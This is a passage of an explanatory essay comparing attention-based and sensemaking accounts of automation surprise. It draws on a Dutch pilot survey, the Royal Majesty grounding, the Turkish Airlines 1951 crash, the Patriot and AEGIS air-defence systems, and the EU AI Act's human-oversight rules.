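The accounts disagree partly because they answer different questions, but they also make different predictions about certain people. One example is an unhurried pilot who knows the aircraft well and reads every gauge, but whose colleague has just told her there is a fuel leak. The integrated model gives little reason to expect her to make a mistake, while the sensemaking account gives a strong reason.

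The reverse case is an engineer who designed an automated system and then supervises it for a year without a failure. She knows every mode and exactly what a fault would look like. Parasuraman and Manzey would still expect her to check less as the year goes on, especially when she is busy, because they think expertise doesn't protect people from this. Rankin and colleagues would be less worried, since she can still form detailed expectations about what the system should be doing. If she missed an obvious failure while answering email, it would be hard to attribute the miss to a poor understanding of the system.

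The two accounts also imply different uses of a limited budget. If an airline has one spare hour of simulator time per pilot, the automation bias account supports letting pilots experience the automation failing, so that they keep checking it. The distributed sensemaking account supports giving them varied and ambiguous problems to practise re-framing. In a display redesign, the first account supports adding a signal that draws the pilot's eye back to a neglected mode, while the second supports showing where the mode will take the aircraft. Some designs would do both, but a small cockpit screen and a fixed training budget often force a choice.

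No experiment can settle which account is right about blame. Even if researchers showed that 30% of errors came from not looking and 70% from not understanding, they would still have to decide how often a busy pilot ought to look and how much of a complicated aircraft we can reasonably expect her to understand.

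## What did the survey that compared the two accounts find?

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker tried to choose between the integrated model and the crew–aircraft model using answers from 200 Dutch airline pilots about their own surprises. They concluded that the answers fitted the crew–aircraft model on every point they checked.

The questionnaire was written before the comparison, for a project at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. In *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, Fly-Over (2013) invited members of an online forum for pilots to answer 20 questions, aiming to learn how often automation surprises happen and what causes them. Rankin and colleagues did not publish the crew–aircraft model until 2016, so the questions can't have been written to test it.

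Other pilots came through the Dutch Airline Pilots Association or filled in the questionnaire when they arrived for a flight briefing. Most of them worked for KLM, according to a paper by Karel Hurts and de Boer in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Europe Chapter 2015 Annual Conference* (2016). Just over half were captains. Their experience ranged from 750 to 27,500 flight hours, with a median of 7,500.

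The questionnaire asked pilots about the most recent time the automation had made them wonder, "What is it doing now?" 180 pilots reported such an event.

### The three markers

De Boer and Dekker picked out the questions on which they thought the two models would predict different answers. They called these questions markers.

One marker was how much the surprise had reduced pilots' trust in the system, which they rated from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust). Parasuraman and Manzey had written that a single failure may reduce trust considerably, so de Boer and Dekker counted a large fall as support for the integrated model. But 106 pilots (59%) reported no change, and only 17 (9%) chose 4 or higher.

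Another marker was how the surprise was discovered. In the integrated model, the tendency to be complacent grows as long as nothing contradicts the pilot's trust. De Boer and Dekker took this to mean that an alarm or a colleague would usually have to point out the problem. In the crew–aircraft model, a pilot can re-frame without help once the aircraft behaves differently enough from what he expects. Of the 176 pilots who answered this question, 89% said they had noticed the surprise themselves. An alerting system warned 7%, and the other pilot told 5%. Air traffic control discovered none of the surprises.

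The remaining marker was the cause pilots gave for each event. They could tick as many of nine listed causes as they liked, and add their own. De Boer and Dekker treated over-trust and poor situation awareness as evidence for the integrated model, and lack of knowledge about the system as evidence for the crew–aircraft model. In 63% of the events, pilots named a system malfunction, which de Boer and Dekker interpreted as a failure to understand the system. Of the 315 answers pilots gave, 38 were over-trust or complacency and 25 were poor situation awareness.

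De Boer and Dekker also report that the answers about trust and discovery were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). However, their tests compared the answers with an even spread across the options. For the discovery question, an even spread would mean that air traffic control found a quarter of all surprises. Neither model predicts that, so ruling it out doesn't help to choose between them.

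### Trust after a surprise

Parasuraman and Manzey say only that trust "may" fall when automation fails, and automation can surprise people without failing. The pilot who programmed a new approach while already flying one knew why the aircraft could turn back, so he had no obvious reason to trust it less. A pilot who has typed in the wrong altitude has even less reason to do so. The students whose trust fell sharply in the life-support experiment had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis.

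The machine was also new to those students, so one failure was a large part of what they knew about it. An airline pilot with thousands of hours has seen the automation work on almost every flight, and has probably seen it do odd things. One more surprise shouldn't change the pilot's opinion much, whichever model is right.

The question began by telling pilots that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy. This probably encouraged them to report a fall in trust, so the 59% who reported none is still a solid finding in one respect. But 41% did lose at least a little trust, with 57 pilots choosing 2 or 3 on the scale. According to de Boer and Dekker, the crew–aircraft model predicts that trust will not "necessarily" fall, which would be true whether 10% or 90% of pilots lost trust.

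De Boer and Dekker could have used the same questionnaires for a better test, by comparing trust among pilots who blamed a malfunction with trust among pilots who blamed their own wrong entry. They don't report this comparison. If a malfunction reduced trust no more than a wrong entry did, that would be hard to explain with the integrated model.

### Who noticed the surprise

The survey includes only events that somebody eventually detected, because a pilot can't exclaim "What is it doing now?" about something he hasn't noticed. It therefore can't show how many events went undetected. Similarly, if you asked people about the last spelling mistake they noticed in an email they had sent, most would have spotted it themselves, but their answers wouldn't show how many mistakes they had missed.

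The automation-bias account is largely about failures that people don't detect. If the pilots had noticed 180 mismatches, the survey could have produced the same 89% whether they missed another 10 or another 10,000. To count the missed ones, researchers have to know when something went wrong even if the pilot didn't. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) had 20 airline pilots fly both by hand and with automation, and gave them faults that were hard to notice, such as ice building up on the aircraft. The researchers controlled when each fault began, so they could identify a pilot who never noticed it.

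The prompt may also have made pilots less likely to report surprises that an alarm revealed. A pilot who hears a warning that the autopilot has disconnected knows what has happened, so might not think of it as a "What is it doing now?" moment.

Even if the 89% were accurate for all mismatches, it could fit the integrated model, because a complacent pilot may check the altitude five minutes late and still discover the problem without help. Hurts and de Boer acknowledge in their conference paper that a mismatch may have existed for a while before the pilot notices it, and they compare this to complacency and automation bias. This marker would be a fair test only if the pilots knew how long each mismatch had lasted, which they often couldn't.

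The prediction about alarms and colleagues is also de Boer and Dekker's own inference. Parasuraman and Manzey say that complacency can grow when there is no contradictory feedback, but their model doesn't require that feedback to come from a warning or another person. A pilot can also get it by looking at an instrument.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The percentages for malfunction (63%), over-trust (12%) and poor situation awareness (8%) have different bases, so the comparison of causes may not be the strongest evidence, despite the large gap between malfunction and the other two.

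The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of the 180 events, because 63% of the 315 answers would be about 198 pilots, and only 180 pilots reported an event. But the 12% for over-trust is 38 of the 315 answers. As a share of events, over-trust rises to 21%, and poor situation awareness rises from 8% to 14%.

Lack of knowledge matters most here because it is the cause de Boer and Dekker expected the crew–aircraft model to predict. They report it at 19% and wrong manual input at 24%, but don't say what either is a percentage of. If both were shares of answers, about 60 pilots named lack of knowledge and 76 named wrong input. Adding the malfunctions, over-trust and poor situation awareness would bring the total to 312. That would leave 3 answers for the other four listed causes and everything the pilots added themselves, which is hard to believe. If both were shares of events, 62 answers would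 be left, which is much more plausible.

The table puts all five causes on the same footing, assuming that the 24% and 19% are shares of events.

| Cause | Percentage as published | Number of events | Share of the 180 events | Share of the 315 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | about 113 | 63% | 36% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | about 43 | 24% | 14% |
| Too much trust, or complacency | 12% | 38 | 21% | 12% |
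| Lack of knowledge about the system | 19% | about 34 | 19% | 11% |
| Poor situation awareness | 8% | 25 | 14% | 8% |

On this reading, pilots named over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which reverses the order of the two, but a difference of about four events is too small to mean much. Malfunction and wrong input remain at the top. The new order is probable but not certain, because the 24% and 19% may be percentages of different totals, in which case lack of knowledge might still be ahead.

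De Boer and Dekker also asked pilots how often each factor is involved in surprises in general, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). Wrong input averaged 3.4, lack of knowledge 3.1, over-trust 2.9 and poor situation awareness 2.6. On this question, lack of knowledge was rated higher than over-trust, but only by 0.2 points, and de Boer and Dekker don't report whether the difference is statistically significant. The ratings are also pilots' impressions, and they cover other people's surprises as well as their own.

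### Does "malfunction" mean misunderstanding?

Excluding the malfunction reports, the pilots' explanations for their latest surprise are split roughly evenly between the two models. The result therefore depends on how to interpret those reports, of which there are about 113.

De Boer and Dekker point out that the word could mean that the system was broken, that it followed its program but the program didn't do what the designer intended, or that it did what the designer intended but the pilot expected something else. They argue that strict certification makes broken systems and design errors less likely, so most of the pilots must have misunderstood the automation. They add that cockpit automation is hard to understand because its parts are tightly linked.

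Some of these reports may be mistaken, since pilots sometimes blame a machine for doing what they told it to do. But the argument from reliability is weaker than it seems, because the survey asked about unusual moments rather than ordinary flights. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated from the same survey that a pilot has about three surprises a year. If 63% of them involved a real malfunction, each pilot would meet about two malfunctions a year, or one in roughly 150 flights at the pilots' average of 23 flights a month. Minor faults at that rate would not be remarkable, because certification is strictest about failures that could bring down an aircraft.

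There is also evidence that some surprises begin with faulty equipment. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed incident reports that pilots had sent to NASA's reporting system and traced surprises to many factors, including problems in sensors and other aircraft systems. A pilot surprised by how the aircraft responds to a bad sensor may be right that something has broken.

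De Boer and Dekker say that surprises are more common with higher degrees of automation, where pilots find it harder to form an accurate picture of the system, but the analyses of this survey disagree on that point. De Boer and Hurts report that more complex flight control modes led to more surprises, while the conference paper by Hurts and de Boer reports no significant effect of the degree of automation by itself. About two-thirds of the surprises happened when the flight computer was guiding the aircraft both horizontally and vertically or the aircraft was in approach mode. Airliners spend much of their time flying this way, so that share is not in itself evidence against complex automation.

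Most of the Dutch pilots named a malfunction as a cause of their automation surprise, so they evidently didn't think an event had to be one or the other. Other researchers sometimes do separate the two. *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, a later survey of 92 pilots from airlines, the military and private flying, lists malfunctions and automation surprises as different kinds of event. If the Dutch pilots had made the same distinction, they would have left out events in which their equipment had broken, and de Boer and Dekker's reading would be more convincing.

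Asking the pilots would be the simplest way to find out what they meant. De Boer and Dekker already had short descriptions of the events, which they used to check that pilots had understood the question. Two people who didn't know which result favoured which model could have sorted these descriptions into real failures, design faults and misunderstandings. Some would have been too short to classify, but even a partial sorting would be better than assigning the whole group to one explanation. De Boer and Dekker say that further research into individual surprises could establish whether a mistaken picture of the system caused them.

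Even if de Boer and Dekker are right that most surprises come from misunderstanding, this wouldn't refute the integrated model, because Parasuraman and Manzey exclude errors caused by missing knowledge. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) similarly limits its working definition of complacency to people who check automation too rarely and perform worse as a result. De Boer and Dekker would have shown that the integrated model applies to a minority of surprises. That would help an airline plan its training, but it is a different conclusion from the one they draw.

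### What pilots can report about themselves

De Boer and Dekker accept that their results may be biased because the pilots were volunteers describing past events, and that rating trust after a surprise is difficult. They also accept that researchers have not established a strong link between the trust people report and how little they monitor automation, so even an honest answer about trust would be weak evidence of whether the pilot had been monitoring it.

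They also suggest, calling the idea "slightly far-fetched", that a surprise might hurt a pilot's self-esteem and that believing he discovered it himself might restore it. Pilots may also remember their successes better. This seems less far-fetched given Mosier's simulator study, in which pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. When Fly-Over advertised the questionnaire, a forum member asked whether hindsight would bias pilots' recollections.

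The same concern affects the question about causes. Admitting to a malfunction is easier than admitting to complacency, which is an accusation in most cockpits. Even so, 38 pilots ticked over-trust or complacency as a cause of their own latest surprise. Some may have been repeating a phrase from their training, but the number is more likely to be too low than too high, since a pilot who wasn't checking may not know that he wasn't. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* cites an older survey in which more than half of a group of leading airline captains thought complacency was the leading cause of aviation accidents. Those captains were judging accidents in general rather than their own.

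De Boer and Dekker also decided how to score the answers after the pilots had given them. The March 2017 preprint of *Models of Automation Surprise* has the same results, and its introduction sets out what each model is meant to predict. Only the version published that September explains, in its method section, which answers support which model. This addition made the reasoning clearer, but the questions came from a survey about something else, and the researchers could have chosen different questions or drawn different predictions from the models. For example, a supporter of the integrated model might have used the link between surprises and long duty periods to argue that tired pilots check less.

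### How common and how serious are surprises?

Later researchers have cited the survey mainly for its original purpose, measuring how often surprises happen. The university's research pages list 59 citations for de Boer and Hurts's report on that question and 9 for *Models of Automation Surprise*.

Of the 200 pilots, 186 had experienced at least one automation surprise. The estimate of three a year comes from asking how many flights ago the last one was. The median answer was 20 flights and the average was 71. Turning these answers into a rate is harder than it sounds, and the conference paper shows one way to do it. If N is the number of flights since a pilot's last surprise, the pilot's rate per flight is

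1 / (2 × (N − 0.5)).

The 0.5 corrects for pilots who included the flight with the surprise in their count. The doubling accounts for researchers surveying each pilot at a random point between two surprises, which on average is halfway. Doubling is correct if surprises come at regular intervals. If they come at random, the average time since the last surprise equals the average gap between surprises, so doubling is unnecessary.

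The formula also gives a pilot who had a surprise one flight ago a rate of 1, as if every flight included a surprise. A few pilots like that can raise the average a lot, which is probably why the conference paper's average was 1.44 flights with a surprise per month (about 17 a year) while its median was only 0.40 (about 5 a year).

As a rough check, dividing the average number of flights a year, about 274, by the average of 71 flights since the last surprise gives nearly four surprises a year, or about two if the 71 is doubled. The published estimate of three is therefore reasonable, but the uncertainty is large, and pilots who had recently had a surprise may have been more willing to take part. The estimate also covers only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered.

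Most of these events were minor. In about 90% of them, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or height, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Even at once every three years, an airline's 1,000 pilots would have more than 300 such surprises a year, although two pilots in the same cockpit might report the same event.

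The survey is much less informative about disasters. It recorded only one case of damage in 180 events, which is too few to estimate a rate, and it could not include pilots who died after an automation surprise. For routine flying, de Boer and Hurts provide good evidence that surprises are a normal part of an airline pilot's year and that crews nearly always recover from the ones they notice.

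## Can accident investigations decide between the two accounts?

A survey of pilots can reveal little about surprises that end in disaster. Accident investigators study these surprises with records made at the time, such as voice recordings and logs of speed and course. In two well-documented accidents, one at sea and one in the air, the automation kept using bad data from a sensor, and experienced people noticed too late. Both accounts are meant to explain accidents of this kind.

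### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the position error grew for a day and a half in good weather.

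Soon after departure, the antenna cable on the ship's GPS receiver came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat.

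To detect bad GPS data, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But now both positions were calculated from the same heading and speed, so they agreed. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The radar map therefore showed the ship on its planned route while the ship drifted away from it.

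| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 | The GPS receiver first loses the satellites, about 50 minutes after departure |
| 10 June, 18:45 | The chief officer sees a radar target where he expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It is probably a different buoy |
| 19:20 | The ship passes the buoy, which he can't see because of glare from the sun |
| 19:30 | The master (the ship's captain) asks about the buoy, and the chief officer says they have passed it |
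| 20:00 | The second officer takes over the watch |
| 20:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light, and soon both lookouts report high red lights. The second officer does nothing |
| 21:45 | The master asks about the next buoy. The second officer says he has seen it, but he hasn't |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. The second officer does nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground |

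The NTSB concluded that the officers relied too much on the automated display and were in effect "sailing the map display", and there is good evidence for this. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position every hour, and they copied it from the GPS receiver. They must have read that screen many times, yet all of them testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" on it, although they knew what the letters meant. They seem to have looked at the letters without noticing them.

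The officers also had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. The two receivers normally agreed to within about a mile, and the ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, roughly half a mile an hour. Comparing them once in each four-hour watch would have revealed a growing gap long before the ship reached the shoals. This would have taken almost no effort, so the officers were checking too little by any reasonable standard. That judgement isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the grounding.

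The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions shown by the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship was already many miles off course and investigators found no sign that the Loran-C was faulty. He may have remembered what he normally saw, as the pilots in Mosier's simulator seem to have done.

The attention account does less to explain why the officers felt safe. When the GPS had lost its signal on earlier voyages, the radar map had usually jumped about and the autopilot had sounded a loud alarm. The officers had learned to recognise bad data by these signs, and this time there were none. The NTSB used Wiener and Curry's term "primary/backup inversion" for cases where people start to depend on a backup alarm and stop watching the main indicator.

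The sensemaking account also explains the master's mistake better. He visited the bridge repeatedly, looked at the chart and the map, and asked his officers about the buoys. A researcher counting his checks would probably have called him careful. But the chart and the map both used the GPS position, and the chief officer had identified the first buoy partly because it was where he expected it from the GPS. The chief officer also didn't mention that he had never seen the buoy. In the fuel leak case, too, one person passed on a conclusion without the doubt that should have gone with it.

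When the next buoy did not appear, the second officer thought "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy", which is a clear example of preserving a frame. But that doesn't explain why he told the master he had seen the buoy. He knew he hadn't, and his false report deprived the master of a chance to discover the error. An account that looks for the sense in what people did can explain his confidence, but it shouldn't treat the false report as a misunderstanding.

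*On Your Watch*, a paper on automation in navigation, retells the grounding to ask how automated systems could become better "teamplayers". The NTSB would probably not have objected, since it listed over-reliance as only one of four parts of the probable cause. The others were the cruise line's poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course.

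The finding of over-reliance also doesn't independently support the automation-bias account. The NTSB cited Parasuraman's 1993 experiments and a chapter by Mosier and Skitka in its analysis, so the investigators used that research to interpret what the officers did. This was a sensible way to investigate, but it means the report doesn't test the research.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The captain was instructing a first officer who was new to the airline, and a third pilot was there as safety pilot to point out anything they missed.

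The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the loss of speed to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left-hand altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air, and it did not register a fault. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used this altimeter, so it went into a mode meant for the last few feet before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which read correctly, so it continued to fly the approach. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path.

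| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:15 | A landing-gear warning sounds above 8,000 feet, and the captain says "radio altimeter" |
| 10:24:13 | The crew start a steep descent from 2,000 feet. The engines go to idle and the display shows "RETARD" |
| 10:24:36 | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure |
| 10:25:04 | The aircraft passes 1,000 feet before the crew have finished preparing to land |
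| 10:25:17 | The captain begins reading the landing checklist |
| 10:25:23 | The speed falls below the 144 knots the crew have selected |
| 10:25:47 | The control column shakes to warn of a stall, at about 460 feet |
| 10:25:56 | The engines' thrust levers go fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | The aircraft hits the ground |

For the first 70 seconds of the descent, the crew wanted idle power. Air traffic control had kept them high and turned them towards the runway late, so they had to lose height and speed at the same time. The display also used the word "RETARD" for an ordinary reduction in power.

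The Board asked Dekker to analyse the crew's part in the accident, and in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) he called it an automation surprise. The pilots knew about the fault in the left altimeter, but they were using the right autopilot, which had its own altimeter. Their manuals and training gave them no way to know that the autothrottle still depended on the left one. Dekker argued that they could reasonably have believed their settings protected them from the fault.

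This explains well why the pilots continued after two remarks about the altimeter. An account based on attention adds little, because the pilots had noticed the fault but did not know enough to see what it meant. Parasuraman and Manzey exclude such cases from their integrated model.

The last 24 seconds before the stall warning are harder to explain in this way. A pilot doesn't need to know which altimeter the autothrottle uses to see that the aircraft is too slow. Dekker replied that the crew had to notice that the aircraft didn't stop slowing down when it should have, and people find it hard to notice when something doesn't happen. But this argument works best for the moment when the speed passed 144 knots. Soon afterwards the crew could also see the nose rising unusually high, and for the last nine seconds the box around the speed was amber and flashing.

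The attention account's simple explanation is that all three pilots were busy. The captain was reading the checklist and the first officer was answering. They also spent nine seconds getting the speed brakes ready, and the safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down. During the checklist, the captain called out "500 feet". The Dutch Safety Board pointed out that the speed, about 125 knots, was shown at the same eye level on the other side of his display.

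That still doesn't establish that the crew were complacent. They might have neglected the speed because they trusted the autothrottle to hold it, or because the checklist would have distracted them in any aircraft. To tell which, we would have to know how closely they watched the speed when they controlled the power by hand.

The display may have contributed too. The Dutch Safety Board cited Hutchins's work on how crews and their instruments keep track of speeds to argue that a pilot could judge speed at a glance from the needle on an old round dial. On the newer display, the pilot has to read a number and think about it. The Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning, a remedy that either account could support.

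The crew might still have recovered after the stall warning, since the aircraft recovered in simulator tests when the pilots selected full power immediately. The first officer probably pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but he seems to have stopped when the captain took control, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The engines were not set to full power until nine seconds after the warning. The pilots pushed the levers without first disconnecting the autothrottle, which suggests that they didn't know which mode it was in, as both Dekker and the Board observed.

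Dekker and the Dutch Safety Board had the same recordings but disagreed about the approach. Dekker found no persuasive reason to call it rushed, because the crew had lowered the landing gear early and had little left to do. The Board wrote that the crew were preparing to land "under pressure". It concluded that the captain should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, as the airline's procedures required.

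SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* criticizes the official report for lacking a meaningful summary of how much each factor mattered. The criticism is fair, but such a summary may be impossible to write. The aircraft would probably not have crashed if the altimeter had worked, if the captain had abandoned the landing, or if somebody had looked at the speed, so there is no obvious way to say that one of these failures was 40% of the cause.

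Interested parties may also influence how much weight a report gives to each factor. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, a 2020 New York Times investigation claimed that the Dutch report left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. The published report does criticise Boeing, notably for not warning pilots after discussing two similar incidents in 2004.

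### Why the missed cue looks obvious

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that people should have seen it coming. When you reread a detective novel, the clues stand out because you know who did it. On a first reading, they are mixed in with hundreds of details that turn out not to matter.

An investigator works backwards from an accident, so she finds the cues that pointed to it. The crew didn't know the accident was coming and had no reason to pick out those cues from everything else they could see and hear. Dekker distinguishes data that were available, meaning physically present, from data that were observable, meaning the crew could notice them given the display and their other tasks. The letters "DR" were available to the officers of the Royal Majesty for 33 hours, but they were much less observable because they were tiny and in another part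 of the bridge.

An investigator also has more time than the crew had. Dekker spent months studying a few minutes of flight, and he points out that the crew had about as long to recover as it takes to read a few sentences.

He also objects to explanations that begin "if only they had". These can identify a remedy, but they don't explain what people did. For example, the officers of the Royal Majesty normally set its shallow-water alarm to sound at 3 metres below the keel, but on this voyage it was set to 0, as it would be in port. The NTSB calculated that the usual setting could have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. That is a good reason to check the alarm before leaving port, but it doesn't explain why nobody did.

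We can limit hindsight bias by asking whether a rule already in force required action on a cue. The master's standing orders required the second officer to report that he had not seen the buoy, so we can criticise his silence without knowing that the ship ran aground. No such order seems to have covered the yellow light, whose importance is much clearer to someone who has the correct position on a chart.

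Even when a crew broke a rule, the violation may explain less about the accident than it seems to. The Dutch Safety Board cited Flight Safety Foundation research which found that many landings follow approaches that don't fully meet the official criteria. If crews often land safely after such approaches, failing to meet the criteria can't be enough to cause a crash, though it may still be dangerous.

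Looking at events from the crew's point of view reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it. Dekker also knew how the flight ended, which is why he gives so much attention to a brief remark about an altimeter at 8,000 feet. He accepts that the data can never fully settle why people acted as they did, and that the conclusions of such an analysis "may remain infinitely negotiable".

### Similar weapons in different organisations

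Comparing cases can help. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at a threat without a human command, although a person can stop them. Because the technology is similar, CSET attributes much of the difference in how people use it to differences between the two services.

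In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Critics said that Patriot training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. The system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for enemy ones, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only semi-automatic and a person confirmed the wrong target.

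Confirming the wrong target was a commission error by the definitions used in psychology. But CSET attributes it mostly to doctrine, training and the system's earlier success, rather than to anything peculiar to the operator. It uses the term "automation bias" for an explanation that a sensemaking researcher could largely accept. The terms used in a report are therefore a poor guide to which account its authors support.

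The Navy preferred to have people make decisions. Several trained sailors worked on identifying each aircraft, and a training manual warned them that some of the identification equipment might not be working properly. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

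This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the crew would have done better to believe the machine. It fits the sensemaking account well. The crew were already fighting Iranian ships, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, so they had strong reasons to expect a hostile aircraft. But they were also under extreme stress, and an attention researcher could say that they misread the display because they were overloaded.

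The comparison is more informative than a single accident because it suggests that organisations can push people towards trusting a machine or towards overruling it. It can't show which policy is safer, because the incidents were 15 years apart and the two services were defending against different threats. CSET also picked the incidents because they ended badly, and doesn't count how often each system's operators made the right decision. CSET concludes that neither policy removes the risk.

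### What one accident can show

A single accident can show that something is possible. Before 2009, Boeing had considered the two earlier incidents in which a faulty altimeter put the autothrottle into its landing mode. It decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. The Amsterdam crash disproved the assumption that they would always do so in time. Its crew did not, even with three pilots in the cockpit and a captain who had flown the 737 for nearly 11,000 hours.

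A single case can't refute either account of why people and automation fail together, because each is compatible with the other's mechanism operating in some cases. The accounts differ over which mechanism matters more, which depends on how often each one operates.

Accident reports can't supply that frequency because, like Rankin's interviews, they leave out uneventful journeys. More than half of the approaches to that runway at Schiphol made the same kind of late turn as flight 1951, and nearly all of those aircraft must have landed safely. Nobody knows how many ships' officers in 1995 completed a voyage safely without ever comparing their two receivers.

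Records sometimes exist of trips that did not end in an accident. The Dutch Safety Board found that faulty altimeter readings were several times as common in airlines' flight data as in pilots' reports. Turkish Airlines crews had experienced two comparable incidents shortly before the crash of flight 1951 and had not reported them, because the fault did not recur on the way home. Recordings of such flights could show how far the speed fell before each crew stepped in, and what they were doing at the time. Late reactions would support the attention account if those crews were usually in the middle of a checklist, and the sensemaking account if they had usually wanted idle power, as the crew of flight 1951 did.

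## How does the dispute bear on people who supervise AI systems?

The term "automation bias" is now part of European law. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable these overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces.

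Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. A looser duty already applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations supplying or using AI must support their staff's "AI literacy", a remedy aimed at the person.

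### What the law asks for

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the drafting history hardly explains why. Overseers can also have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A supplier that worries only about automation bias might encourage overseers to reject good advice.

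Awareness is also a weak remedy. In Skitka's experiments, displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference, and explaining the errors to students reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will only tell people that automation bias exists. They argue that Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because it also requires oversight to be effective.

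But the supplier doesn't control many of the causes. Suppose the pharmacist's prescription software counted as high-risk. Its supplier could display the date of each kidney result, but only the hospital could find cover for her sick colleague on a busy Friday. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That article doesn't mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty to make overseers aware of it plausibly extends to these organisations too.

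Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias, but its other requirements are closer to the sensemaking account. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Understanding the system would have helped the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 more than a warning about automation bias, because nobody had told them that the autothrottle depended on the faulty altimeter.

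When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, so adding a second person doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Keeping the checks separate is probably the important part, because if the first checker tells the second that the match is good, the second may adopt that conclusion, as the captain did with the fuel leak.

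Enforcing the awareness duty will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely proves bias, and that people may disagree about which decision was right. In an example they take from other researchers, an AI system selects job candidates, and its supplier says that the selection rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. If an overseer accepts this result, a record of her decision alone wouldn't show whether she over-relied on the system or decided that a difference of one person in such a small group isn't unfair.

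### What the Safety Report asks for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes no specific policy recommendations. It discusses automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and calls it a "tendency of technology users", which attributes the problem to the person. But it also reports that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

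The possible remedies they list are just as mixed. Some are for the person, such as AI literacy and greater accountability for decisions. Others are for the designer, who could make users adapt to different tasks to keep them engaged. An organisation could also run "reliance drills", which periodically test whether employees rely on AI too much. Calling the problem a bias doesn't commit anyone to retraining the user. CSET's comparison of Patriot and AEGIS also used the term, but attributed much of the trouble to doctrine and training.

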